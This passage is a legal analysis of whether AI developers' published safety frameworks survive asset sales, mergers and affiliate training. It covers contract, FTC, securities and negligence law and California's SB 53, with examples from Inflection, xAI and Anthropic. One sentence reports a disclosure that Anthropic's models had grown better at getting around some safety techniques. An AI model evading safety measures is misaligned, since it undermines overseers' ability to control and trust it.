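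An affiliate clause can still be useful in a contract if A promises how its affiliates will behave. Suppose A promises a hospital that A and its affiliates will keep a safeguard, and C drops it. The hospital can sue A for breaking its promise, but not C. A can make a subsidiary it controls comply, but not a sister company controlled only by their common owners. The hospital can bind C only with C's signature or proof that C authorised A to sign for it.

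The clause can fail even because of what "affiliate" means. In 1961 the jazz composer Duke Ellington signed a royalty contract with a group of music publishers that included Mills Music and "any other affiliate" of it. The contract gave him half of the net revenue that the group actually received from abroad. Foreign publishers kept half of what they collected and sent the rest to the United States. EMI later took over Mills Music and used foreign publishers that it owned, so both halves now went to EMI companies. Ellington's grandson argued that these publishers were affiliates too, so the share they kept should count as the group's revenue. Had he won, Ellington's heirs would have received $50 instead of $25 on every $100 collected abroad.

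In *Ellington v. EMI Music* (2014), New York's highest court held that "affiliate" covers only companies that were affiliates when the parties signed, unless the contract has wording that covers future affiliates. C did not exist when A published its policy, so it would fall outside the clause on this reading. A could include C by writing "affiliates now existing or formed later", but C would still not have agreed to anything.

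### Anti-avoidance wording

A judge applying A's anti-avoidance clause would first ask which obligation the transaction avoided. If A had no obligation to anyone to keep a safeguard, selling the weights to a company without that safeguard deprived no one of anything they were entitled to.

Contract law gives some protection against avoidance even if the parties wrote none into the contract. Under section 205 of the Restatement, each party must act in good faith when it performs or enforces a contract. Suppose A had contracted to keep a safeguard on every model it trained for three years, then moved all its training to C only to avoid that obligation. A would have complied with the contract's wording, but a court could find that A had deprived the other party of what that party had bargained for.

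The California Supreme Court held in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000) that the duty of good faith cannot impose obligations beyond the terms of the contract. If the contract expressly lets A sell its models to anyone, the duty is unlikely to stop the sale. An express anti-avoidance clause is therefore worth having in a contract, because it can name the transactions that worry the parties and set a consequence for each.

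The duty also depends on a contract. In *Racine & Laramie v. Department of Parks and Recreation* (1992), a shop in a California state park complained that the state had negotiated in bad faith over changes to its lease. The appeal court rejected the claim because nothing in the existing contract obliged the state to negotiate those changes. A reader of A's policy who has no contract with A has a weaker claim than the shop, which had a lease.

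### The four events as a statement and as a contract

The table covers the four events from Company A's story twice, with a separate row for each kind of merger. The third column is for the case where A has made the policy, with its three clauses, part of a contract with someone who can sue.

| Event | The policy is only a statement | The policy is a contract | What is still missing in a contract |
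|---|---|---|---|
| B buys the weights and hires the staff | A can sell freely, and B owes nothing | A may owe compensation for selling without B's agreement to the policy; B owes nothing under it unless B assumed it or an exception applies | B's signature |
| A merges into D | D takes over a policy that it can ignore or delete | D owes whatever A owed | Nothing, unless the contract lets D amend it alone |
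| D buys A by a reverse triangular merger | A keeps its policy, and D's chosen directors can delete it | A still owes what it owed; D owes nothing | D's signature, and a term covering changes of control |
| C trains the next model | A has followed its policy, and C promised nothing | A may owe compensation if it promised that future affiliates would comply, or if it acted in bad faith; C owes nothing | C's signature |
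| A deletes or reinterprets the clause | The change works as soon as A makes it | A must follow the contract's rules on changes, and a court decides what "affiliates" means | Limits on any power A has to amend alone |

Every row fails in the second column because A owes nobody anything. A contract fixes that in every row, but it solves the whole problem only in the direct merger, where the statute passes A's obligations to the surviving company. A contract also helps considerably with deletion, although the *Asmus* decision on Pacific Bell's job-security policy shows that an employer in California can end some promises by giving reasonable notice.

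In the other three rows, the company that will decide whether to use the safeguard has not agreed to use it, and the counterparty can only make A pay. To make A get B's signature before the sale, the contract would have to set that payment above what A gains from the sale or give the counterparty a way to block the sale.

### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi, went through something close to the sale to B. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. The Information put the price at about $650 million. Inflection continued as a separate company under a new chief executive and turned to business customers.

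Both companies had made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the signatories committed, among other things, to test models before release and to protect unreleased weights. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments had no terms for what would happen if a signatory sold its models or lost its staff, and nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them.

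Inflection's commitments therefore stayed with Inflection, which had just lost most of the people who built its models. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024, nine months after the move, and still treated Inflection as a separate signatory. It scored zero on protecting model weights. The score is weak evidence that Inflection broke its commitment, because ten other companies also scored zero and a company might protect its weights without publishing how.

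The staff who moved were still working for a signatory, because Microsoft had itself made the same commitments eight months earlier. Microsoft has since published a safety policy too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, includes Microsoft in its list of twelve developers but not Inflection. If Suleyman and his colleagues had joined a company that had signed nothing, no commitment would have applied to their work there.

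In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the team, together with the licence, counted as a merger under British competition law, and then cleared the deal. A mass hiring can therefore count as a merger under a particular statute, but the decision did not make Microsoft responsible for any of Inflection's promises.

### xAI and SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, published a *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025 and replaced it with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* dated December 30, 2025. About a month later it agreed to become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

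SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) sets out two mergers. First, a new SpaceX subsidiary merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., which survived under SpaceX's ownership, as in a reverse triangular merger. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The agreement's terms and Nevada law govern the effects of both mergers. Under Nevada law, as in Delaware, the surviving company takes on the liabilities of the company that disappears. Anything X.AI Holdings Corp. owed would therefore have passed to X.AI Holdings LLC, not to SpaceX. None of the agreement's nine articles deals with safety commitments.

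The companies benefited from this separation. Reuters, in *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), reported that xAI's debts, legal liabilities and contracts stayed with the subsidiary, which helped shield SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits. People familiar with the deal said the structure also avoided triggering debt terms that could have forced xAI to repay bondholders. xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from the social network X, and the combined company had since borrowed at least $5 billion more.

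Those bondholders had written contracts that protected them against a change of control, which readers of a safety policy do not have. Yet an analyst told Reuters that even an ordinary merger might not have triggered that protection, because the contracts made an exception for Musk and his affiliates, which presumably included SpaceX. Anyone drafting a similar term for a safety policy should check whether its exceptions would cover a buyer that the developer's owner already controls.

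xAI did not abandon its framework after the merger. It issued a new version, which took effect on June 30, 2026, and in which xAI (2026) identifies itself as "xAI LLC". The new version does not mention SpaceX, successors or affiliates. A week later, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, the company took a new name, and in October Musk announced another, SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. A new name does not release a company from its obligations, but a commitment that identifies its maker by a legal name is easier to trace than one that relies on a brand.

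The policy's content changed more than its wording about who was responsible. Under the December version, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The June version has no numerical thresholds. Instead, xAI promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the updated frameworks of xAI and four other developers for having "weak teeth", and noted that they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

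xAI had written in both earlier versions that it planned to keep adjusting the document, and it could have removed the thresholds without a merger, so it would be wrong to blame the merger for their loss. The Future of Life Institute linked the new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. A successor clause in the December version would have made no difference, because the company that made the commitments, or its legal successor, still controlled them and chose to change them.

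xAI also lost some of its founders. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's filings for its stock-market listing omitted an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Inflection's commitments had stayed with the company when its staff moved to a new employer, whereas xAI's framework came under a new owner along with the company.

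SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls Grok "our family of frontier models" and defines "our" to include SpaceX's subsidiaries. This wording is normal in a prospectus and is not a promise about safety. But only xAI LLC makes the commitments in the June framework. If SpaceX had a different subsidiary train the next Grok, that subsidiary would be in the same position as C, and anyone relying on the framework would need to find out whether the subsidiary had signed anything.

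## Checking for liability under consumer protection, securities and negligence law

Someone who cannot show that A, B or C made them a binding promise may still have a claim. American law holds companies responsible for misleading people and for injuring them through carelessness, and neither kind of claim requires a contract. If A tells a hospital that A's model has a safeguard that A has already removed, the hospital can complain that A misled it, even if A was never obliged to provide the safeguard.

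This is the best objection to the view that voluntary policies have no legal force. It works against a developer that leaves a policy on its website and secretly ignores it. A's plan is harder to challenge because A will delete the clause on Monday and sell the weights on Tuesday. A company that openly withdraws a statement has usually stopped misleading people with it.

### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said or omitted something in a way that was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. The FTC need not prove that the company intended to deceive or, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments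 to the agency, that the statement actually deceived any particular customer. The Northwest Airlines passengers lost partly because they did not claim to have read the privacy policy, but that would not have prevented the FTC from proving deception.

The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* that the FTC could enforce the 2023 White House commitments. The agency has already sued companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, including companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programmes on transferring Europeans' data. The firm conceded that the AI commitments left "wiggle room", but said the FTC considers the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, not a contracts lawyer. An FTC lawyer might therefore quote the Anthropic insider's admission in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to read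 the policy as more binding than it was. Kelley Drye also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have tested this approach less often than the number of cases suggests.

The argument works best for statements about what a company is doing now. Anthropic has a web page, last updated on July 23, 2026, about how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. If a developer wrote on such a page that it had tested a model when it had not, the statement would be false when it was made. A promise about the future, however, misleads people if the developer never meant to keep it or continues to display it after ceasing to comply.

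A successor clause may be misleading in itself. A states that its policy binds "A, its successors, assigns and affiliates", but B and C have not agreed to anything, so the statement is wrong about their legal position. A hospital might take it as an assurance that anyone running the model in three years would have to keep the safeguard, and choose A over a rival for that reason. The clause would then increase A's legal risk without imposing any duty on B. "A will not sell its model weights unless the buyer signs this policy" is safer wording, because it describes only A's own conduct.

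The FTC seems unlikely to bring such a case in 2026. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the agency no longer treats AI tools as unlawful just because someone might misuse them, but still pursues false claims about what products can do. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It has finalised an order against Workado, which had allegedly exaggerated the accuracy of its detector for AI-written text, and proposed an $18 million judgment against Air AI over claims about earnings and refunds. None of the cases DiResta discusses involves a promise to reduce catastrophic risk.

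The $18 million judgment is also only 6% of the $300 million that A would save by dropping its safeguard. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) also made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money.

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until July 31, gives some guidance on how openly A would have to announce a change. It concerns developers that secretly steer a model's answers towards goals its users would not expect. DiResta explains that such a developer could avoid deceiving users by telling them, but only if the disclosure was conspicuous enough to change their expectations. Fine print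 in the terms of service would not be enough. By the same reasoning, a line in A's amendment log might not correct an impression created by A's advertising, so A would be wise to write to its customers before Monday.

In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the proposal, arguing that a developer's choices about a model's answers are protected speech. But they accept that the FTC has authority over AI companies' "security representations" and "marketing claims". That authority would cover a false claim about how well a developer guards its weights.

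A clear announcement would leave new customers with little to complain about, but existing customers might have a better argument. In *Gateway Learning* (2004), a company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information. The FTC objected when the company rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held. A hospital that had paid A for a year's service could make a similar complaint, but its position would be weaker because it could stop using the model, whereas Gateway's customers could not take their information back.

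Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and many of those laws let consumers sue too. In California, a private claimant under the main unfair-competition statute must have lost money or property. The hospital might qualify because it paid A $200,000 more than a rival had quoted, but a campaigner who only trusted the policy would not. California's frontier-AI statute separately prohibits some false statements about safety.

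### Holding a later owner to an earlier owner's promise

In *Negotiated Data Solutions* (2008), the FTC went beyond deception and held a company to a public promise that an earlier owner of its patents had made. According to the agency's account in the Federal Register (2008), a working group at the IEEE, an engineers' organisation that sets technical standards, was developing a faster version of Ethernet, the standard for connecting computers in local networks, in 1994. The group wanted new equipment to work with old. National Semiconductor offered a technology called NWay that made this possible, and wrote that if the IEEE adopted it, National would license it to anyone for a single payment of $1,000. The IEEE adopted NWay and in 1995 published the new standard, which came to dominate local networks. Manufacturers could then no longer realistically switch from NWay to another technology.

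In 1998 National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by some of its former employees. It gave Vertical a copy of the letter, and their contract noted that technical standards might have "encumbered" some of the patents. In 2002 Vertical told the IEEE that it was replacing the $1,000 offer with "reasonable" terms, and began to demand much higher fees. In late 2003 it transferred the patents to Negotiated Data Solutions, or N-Data, a company owned by Vertical's patent lawyer. N-Data knew about the $1,000 offer but refused to honour it, and threatened to sue manufacturers that would not pay more.

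The FTC voted three to two to accuse N-Data of violating Section 5. It alleged that N-Data had used an unfair method of competition by exploiting manufacturers that could not leave the standard, and had also engaged in an unfair practice. It did not allege deception, since N-Data had made no promise of its own and nobody claimed that National had lied in 1994. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC counted the manufacturers as consumers and compared them with customers of Orkin, a pest-control company that had promised a fixed annual fee for life and then raised it.

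N-Data was therefore answerable for its own conduct in exploiting a commitment it knew about, so the FTC did not have to show that National's obligation had passed to N-Data. The agency noted that contract law may not help when many of the injured companies have no contract with the patent owner. It may not help readers of a safety policy for the same reason, since they have no contract with the company that issued it.

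N-Data settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the FTC issued its final order, *In the Matter of Negotiated Data Solutions LLC* (2008), that September. Under the settlement, N-Data could not enforce the patents against a company without first offering it the $1,000 licence. If the company ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but had to make a second offer at $35,000. N-Data could transfer the patents only to a single buyer that agreed to be bound by the order, which made this condition a successor clause that the FTC could enforce.

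The FTC's chairman, Deborah Majoras, dissented. She noted that other patent holders had changed their letters after the IEEE approved a standard, and that the IEEE had published Vertical's new terms without objecting. Any manufacturer could have signed a binding agreement with National, but none had tried to accept the $1,000 offer until Vertical had replaced it. Only one had paid materially more than $1,000. Majoras refused to treat large computer manufacturers as consumers in need of protection, and she feared that the majority's theory had no clear limit, since companies often invest in reliance on contracts that the other side might later try to escape.

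Kovacic (2008), the other dissenter, warned in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* that the theory might spread further than the majority intended, because many states interpret their own consumer laws in line with FTC decisions and some allow private claimants to recover triple damages. He also observed that an agency can relax its standards when the company has made clear that it will not fight. This second point limits the case's value to anyone relying on it today, because no judge has ruled on what N-Data did.

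Even the FTC majority wrote that breaking an earlier commitment was not enough by itself to violate Section 5. National had offered a fixed price for the life of its patents, and the IEEE chose NWay because of that offer. A, by contrast, has said publicly that it can amend its policy, and its customers can change models more easily than an industry can replace Ethernet. The injury differs too, because N-Data demanded measurable sums of money, while a buyer that drops a safeguard creates a risk that may never lead to harm. B would also argue that customers benefit from getting its next model sooner.

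A developer could make a promise much closer to National's. Suppose A writes to a group of hospitals that it and any later owner of the model will keep the safeguard until 2032. The hospitals choose the model for that reason and spend $500 million building a shared records system around it. B then buys the weights, knowing about the letter, and removes the safeguard. The promise would have a fixed term, and the hospitals would have relied on it and would face a large cost to leave. A could help them by giving B the letter and stating in the sale contract that the weights are subject to it, much as National did. The hospitals would still need an agency willing to use its power over unfair practices in this way, and in 2026 the FTC is moving away from broad theories about AI.

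In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), law professor Jorge Contreras proposed another way to enforce patent pledges like National's. He argued that courts should presume that the market has relied on a public pledge, so that individual manufacturers would not have to prove they had read and trusted it. The idea comes from securities law, where courts often presume that investors rely on a company's public statements through the share price. Such a presumption would help A's customers, few of whom have read the policy, but A could still amend the policy.

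Patent pledges are also easier to enforce than safety policies. A patent owner needs a court's help to collect from an unwilling manufacturer, so a judge can enforce the pledge by refusing that help. B doesn't need a court's help to run a model without a safeguard, so someone would have to obtain an order against B and then check that B obeyed it.

If D buys the whole of A and keeps the business running, ordinary deception rules may be enough. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp would have to keep honouring its privacy promises after the sale. The letter was a warning rather than a ruling, and it concerned a service that kept its name and users. If D left A's policy on A's website while ignoring it, A, now under D's control, would still be making the misleading statement. But if B released the model under a new name and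 published no policy, it would not have misled anyone about its safeguards.

### Misleading investors

Investors can sue under two main federal rules. Under Rule 10b-5, which covers any sale of shares, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that it caused them a loss. Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements that companies file before selling shares to the public, is stricter on companies because buyers of those shares do not have to prove that the company knew a statement was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue.

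A company's policy on how it intends to behave often does not count as a statement of fact. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), investors sued over HP's code of conduct. Chief executive Mark Hurd had promoted the code, then resigned in 2010 after HP found that he had broken it, and the share price fell. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because HP had used the code to describe how it wanted people to behave, without asserting that everyone was doing so. The judges reasoned that if a code counted as such an assertion, almost any misconduct at a company with one could become securities fraud.

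Another federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law and expected to keep devoting significant resources to compliance. Regulators later found serious failures in its Medicare business and temporarily stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. The court held that the statements were too general for a reasonable investor to treat as an assurance that Cigna was complying.

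Investors have had more success suing over more specific safety statements. Massey Energy, a coal company, had published accident rates and described its safety record as better than the industry average. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Investors alleged that Massey had misled them about safety, and in 2012 a federal court in West Virginia let the case go ahead.

AI developers' statements vary in the same way. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which is closer to Cigna's general assurances. xAI's earlier rule about restricted questions, with its limit of 1 in 20, is much easier to check. A developer that published such a rule while releasing a model it knew had failed the test would struggle to argue that the rule was only an aspiration.

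Anthropic filed for its public offering on October 26, 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its corporate structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, which investors would find hard to prove false. The filing's warnings are more specific. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. An investor who had read all this would struggle to argue that they expected Anthropic to pause alone.

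Warning investors that something might happen does not protect a company if it has already happened. The Ninth Circuit applied that principle in 2021 to Alphabet, Google's parent company, in a case about a privacy flaw that Google had found but not disclosed. A would face the same problem if it warned investors that it "may" relax a safeguard it had already removed. Someone checking Anthropic's filing should search it for the Responsible Scaling Policy by name, note any sentence that reserves a right to change the policy, and compare what Anthropic tells investors about its safeguards with its latest Risk Report.

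These claims can be large enough to affect A's decision. Suppose A is publicly traded with a market value of $100 billion. It secretly drops the safeguard, an accident reveals this, and the share price falls by 5%. If investors had bought a quarter of the shares during the deception and still held them, they would have lost up to $1.25 billion, over four times what A saved. If A had a 10% chance of having to pay that sum, its expected cost would be $125 million, and dropping the safeguard would still be worthwhile. At a 25% chance, the expected cost would be about $313 million, and keeping the safeguard would be slightly cheaper.

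A can avoid this risk by announcing the deletion, because investors who buy afterwards know the clause is gone. Earlier investors may lose money on the news, but a change of plan does not make the old statement false unless A was already planning the change when it made the statement.

A buyer can end up paying for what the previous management told investors. Alpha Natural Resources bought Massey in 2011 and later agreed to pay $265 million to settle a case brought by Massey's investors. If A merged into D, D would likewise take on any claims about A's past statements, whereas B would normally avoid them by buying only the weights. Neither B nor D would have to follow A's policy in future, but each would be responsible for what it told its own investors, which could include A's policy if it republished the text as its own.

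### Injuring people through carelessness

People injured by a model can sue for negligence without showing that anyone misled them. They must show that the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused their injury. They usually must have suffered physical injury or property damage, because courts seldom compensate people who had no dealings with the developer for purely financial losses. They may also struggle to prove that a missing safeguard caused the harm, particularly if a criminal used the model.

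*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. It cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugs had no radio, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A company therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. The paper's argument mainly concerns general frameworks, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards agency. A developer's own policy is weaker evidence of what the whole industry should do, but better evidence of what that developer knew.

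Suppose A's $300 million safeguard would lower the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so on the tugboat reasoning A should pay for it. Claimants would need expert evidence for those figures. A's policy would help them, because A had written that the risk was serious enough to require the safeguard.

American courts often let juries consider a company's own safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of a police department's driving rules in a case about a fatal collision with a police car. But courts generally do not treat every breach of such rules as negligence, because a company may set itself a higher standard than reasonable care and judges do not want to discourage that. Developers may still respond by writing vaguer policies. Kierans and colleagues expect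 careful documentation to reduce responsible developers' liability. This is plausible for a developer that can produce records of the tests it ran, but records showing that it skipped a safeguard it had announced would increase its liability.

Deleting the clause on Monday would help A less under negligence law than under the other laws. A's duty to take reasonable care does not come from the policy, so it continues after the deletion, and claimants could still use the old text to show that A understood the risk. A might reply that it had found a better safeguard or that new tests had shown less danger. That defence would fail if A's emails showed that it only wanted to save $300 million.

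The general duty of care also applies to B, C and D if they run the model, whether or not they have agreed to A's policy. An injured person could sue B for its own carelessness and cite A's policy as a public warning that B ignored. Negligence law therefore gives every later user of the weights some reason to keep the safeguard. But B only has to do what a reasonable developer would do, which may be less than A promised. A might also be liable if it sold the weights to a buyer it knew would run them dangerously. Courts have held people liable for lending a car to a driver they knew was unfit, but courts disagree about whether that rule covers sales.

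A separate rule covers safety work that one company does for another. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that undertakes a service for someone else must perform it with reasonable care if it should recognise that the service is necessary to protect outsiders. A careless company is liable for physical harm if any of these conditions applies:

- its carelessness increased the risk
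- it had taken over a duty that the other company owed to the outsiders
- the harm occurred because the other company or the outsiders relied on its work

It can be liable even if it did the work for nothing.

A's policy does not fit this rule well, because A tests its own models for itself. The rule is more useful when related companies share safety staff. If A's team tests a model that C trained, A is providing a service to C, and people the model injures might sue A for careless testing. If D buys A and takes over safety testing, D may be liable for its own work, although owners are not normally liable for what their subsidiaries do.

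The safety work must be connected closely enough to the product that caused the injury. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which part-owned the manufacturer and had researched the toxicity of silicones for it. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because the research was too remote from the implants for Dow Chemical to have recognised it as necessary to protect the patients. On that reasoning, sharing general safety research with C would probably not make A responsible for C's next model, but approving that model for release might.

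Compensation for carelessness is also limited by what a company can pay. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If A and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion, lowering the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point would save them only $200 million in expected compensation. The safeguard costs $300 million, so a company that cared only about money would skip it, even though it would prevent $500 million of expected harm.

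## Checking whether a statute makes the published framework binding

At least until someone gets hurt, Company A can avoid most of the claims described so far by announcing that it is dropping its safeguard. A legislature can restrict that option by requiring developers to follow the safety documents they publish. The state can then punish a breach without proving a bargain, a misleading statement or an injury.

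California was the first state to do this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The act can give a successor clause some legal force, but only if A puts the clause in the right document, and A can later remove it.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duty falls on large frontier developers, companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. The act defines this framework as written protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident,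 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or escapes control.

If A breaks its own framework, it breaks state law. The state could therefore enforce a successor clause if A moved it into the framework. The clause would fit naturally in the description the act requires of how developers protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A could write that it authorises a transfer only if the buyer has signed the framework. If A then sold unreleased weights to B without B's signature, A would violate the act but B would not, because each developer has to follow only its own framework.

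But the act doesn't require A to write anything so specific. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described it as a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A could cover the security of its weights with a paragraph on encryption that doesn't mention sales.

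A can also change the framework. If the change is material, the act requires A to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but not to give notice beforehand. OpenAI appears to read the act this way, since it promises in its own framework to publish changes and reasons "within 30 days of the update". On that reading, A could delete the clause, sell the weights the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. California's Attorney General could argue that A has to comply with the framework it has published, so the old text applies until the new one is on the website. That would be a sensible rule, but the act does not state it. The act also sets no test for a good justification, so it might be enough for A to say that its competitors do not do this.

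Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the law ensures developers cannot abandon such commitments "quietly". That is a fair description of the 30-day rule if "quietly" is taken literally, since developers can still abandon the commitments openly.

SB 53 also prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It prohibits all frontier developers, whatever their size, from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This second ban also covers statements outside the framework, such as those in a voluntary safety policy, an advertisement or a letter to a customer. If A has switched off the safeguard but states in its policy that it is running, A may violate SB 53 even though the act does not require A to follow the policy.

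A statement is exempt if A made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption makes the statute more lenient than federal deception law, under which the FTC does not have to prove intent. A would struggle to use the exemption if it told hospitals that its policy "binds successors" after its own lawyers had advised that B would owe nothing.

### What a violation costs

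A large frontier developer that breaks its framework, makes a prohibited statement, or fails to publish or report what the act requires faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The committee's analysis lists both among the provisions that legislators cut back or dropped to meet opponents' concerns.

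A would save $300 million by skipping the safeguard. One maximum penalty is $1 million, a third of one percent of that saving. If A put the chance of paying it at one in ten, the expected cost would be $100,000.

The act has no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty depends on how a court counts them. Suppose A's framework requires the safeguard and A releases its model 90 days early without it. A court might treat the release as one violation and impose at most $1 million, or treat each day as a new violation and impose up to $90 million. If A had also assured 40 customers in writing that the safeguard was in place, the Attorney General could try to add 40 violations for false statements. To match A's savings, the state would need 300 violations, each penalized at the maximum.

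California judges have sometimes counted a large number of violations in a single case under the state's older consumer laws, which also set penalties per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. A developer that sent a false safety assurance to thousands of business customers might face a similar calculation, but one that made a single bad decision about one model probably would not.

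A would worry more about a court order to restore the safeguard than about a fine. SB 53 does not provide for such an order, but it preserves remedies under other laws. California's unfair-competition statute lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, and courts often treat a breach of another statute as unlawful for this purpose. The hospital that paid A $200,000 more than a rival had quoted might also sue under the unfair-competition statute, since SB 53 restricts only who may recover the civil penalty. A would answer that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state. The hospital's argument is plausible, but relying on it would be risky until a court has accepted it.

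The state would also have to find out about the breach. Without audits, it would depend heavily on A's staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and failing to follow the framework is a violation. An employee whom A punished for reporting could sue A and recover legal fees. If the employee showed that the report contributed to the punishment, A would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, so an outside evaluator who discovered the sale to B would need protection from another source.

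### Whether the act reaches B, C and D

SB 53 has no successor or anti-avoidance rule. It defines "affiliate" in the usual way, but uses the word only to determine whether a developer passes the $500 million revenue threshold.

The rest depends on how the statute defines a frontier developer, which is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition is based on who did the training, but after a sale the danger comes from whoever runs the model.

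If B buys A's weights and only runs them, B has not trained a model. New York's law uses the same definition, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads it to exclude companies that only use, deploy, license or host models that others developed. On this reading, B needs no framework, does not have to report safety incidents, and may make statements about catastrophic risk that SB 53 would forbid A to make, though ordinary deception law would still apply to those statements.

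A remains a frontier developer after the sale because it "has trained" the model. But its framework only has to apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and A would argue that the model now belongs to B.

The result changes if B has already trained its own frontier model. B is then a frontier developer, and the act does not limit "the large frontier developer's frontier models" to those the developer trained itself. B's framework should therefore cover the weights it bought from A. B could still write a framework that omits A's safeguard.

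Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to change how it behaves, is harder to classify. Suppose A used 5 × 10^26 operations to train the model and B fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24. Under the act, operations from both the original training run and later fine-tuning count toward whether a model is a frontier model. B's version totals 5.05 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. The Attorney General could argue that B has trained it and is therefore a frontier developer, citing the act's instruction that courts interpret it liberally.

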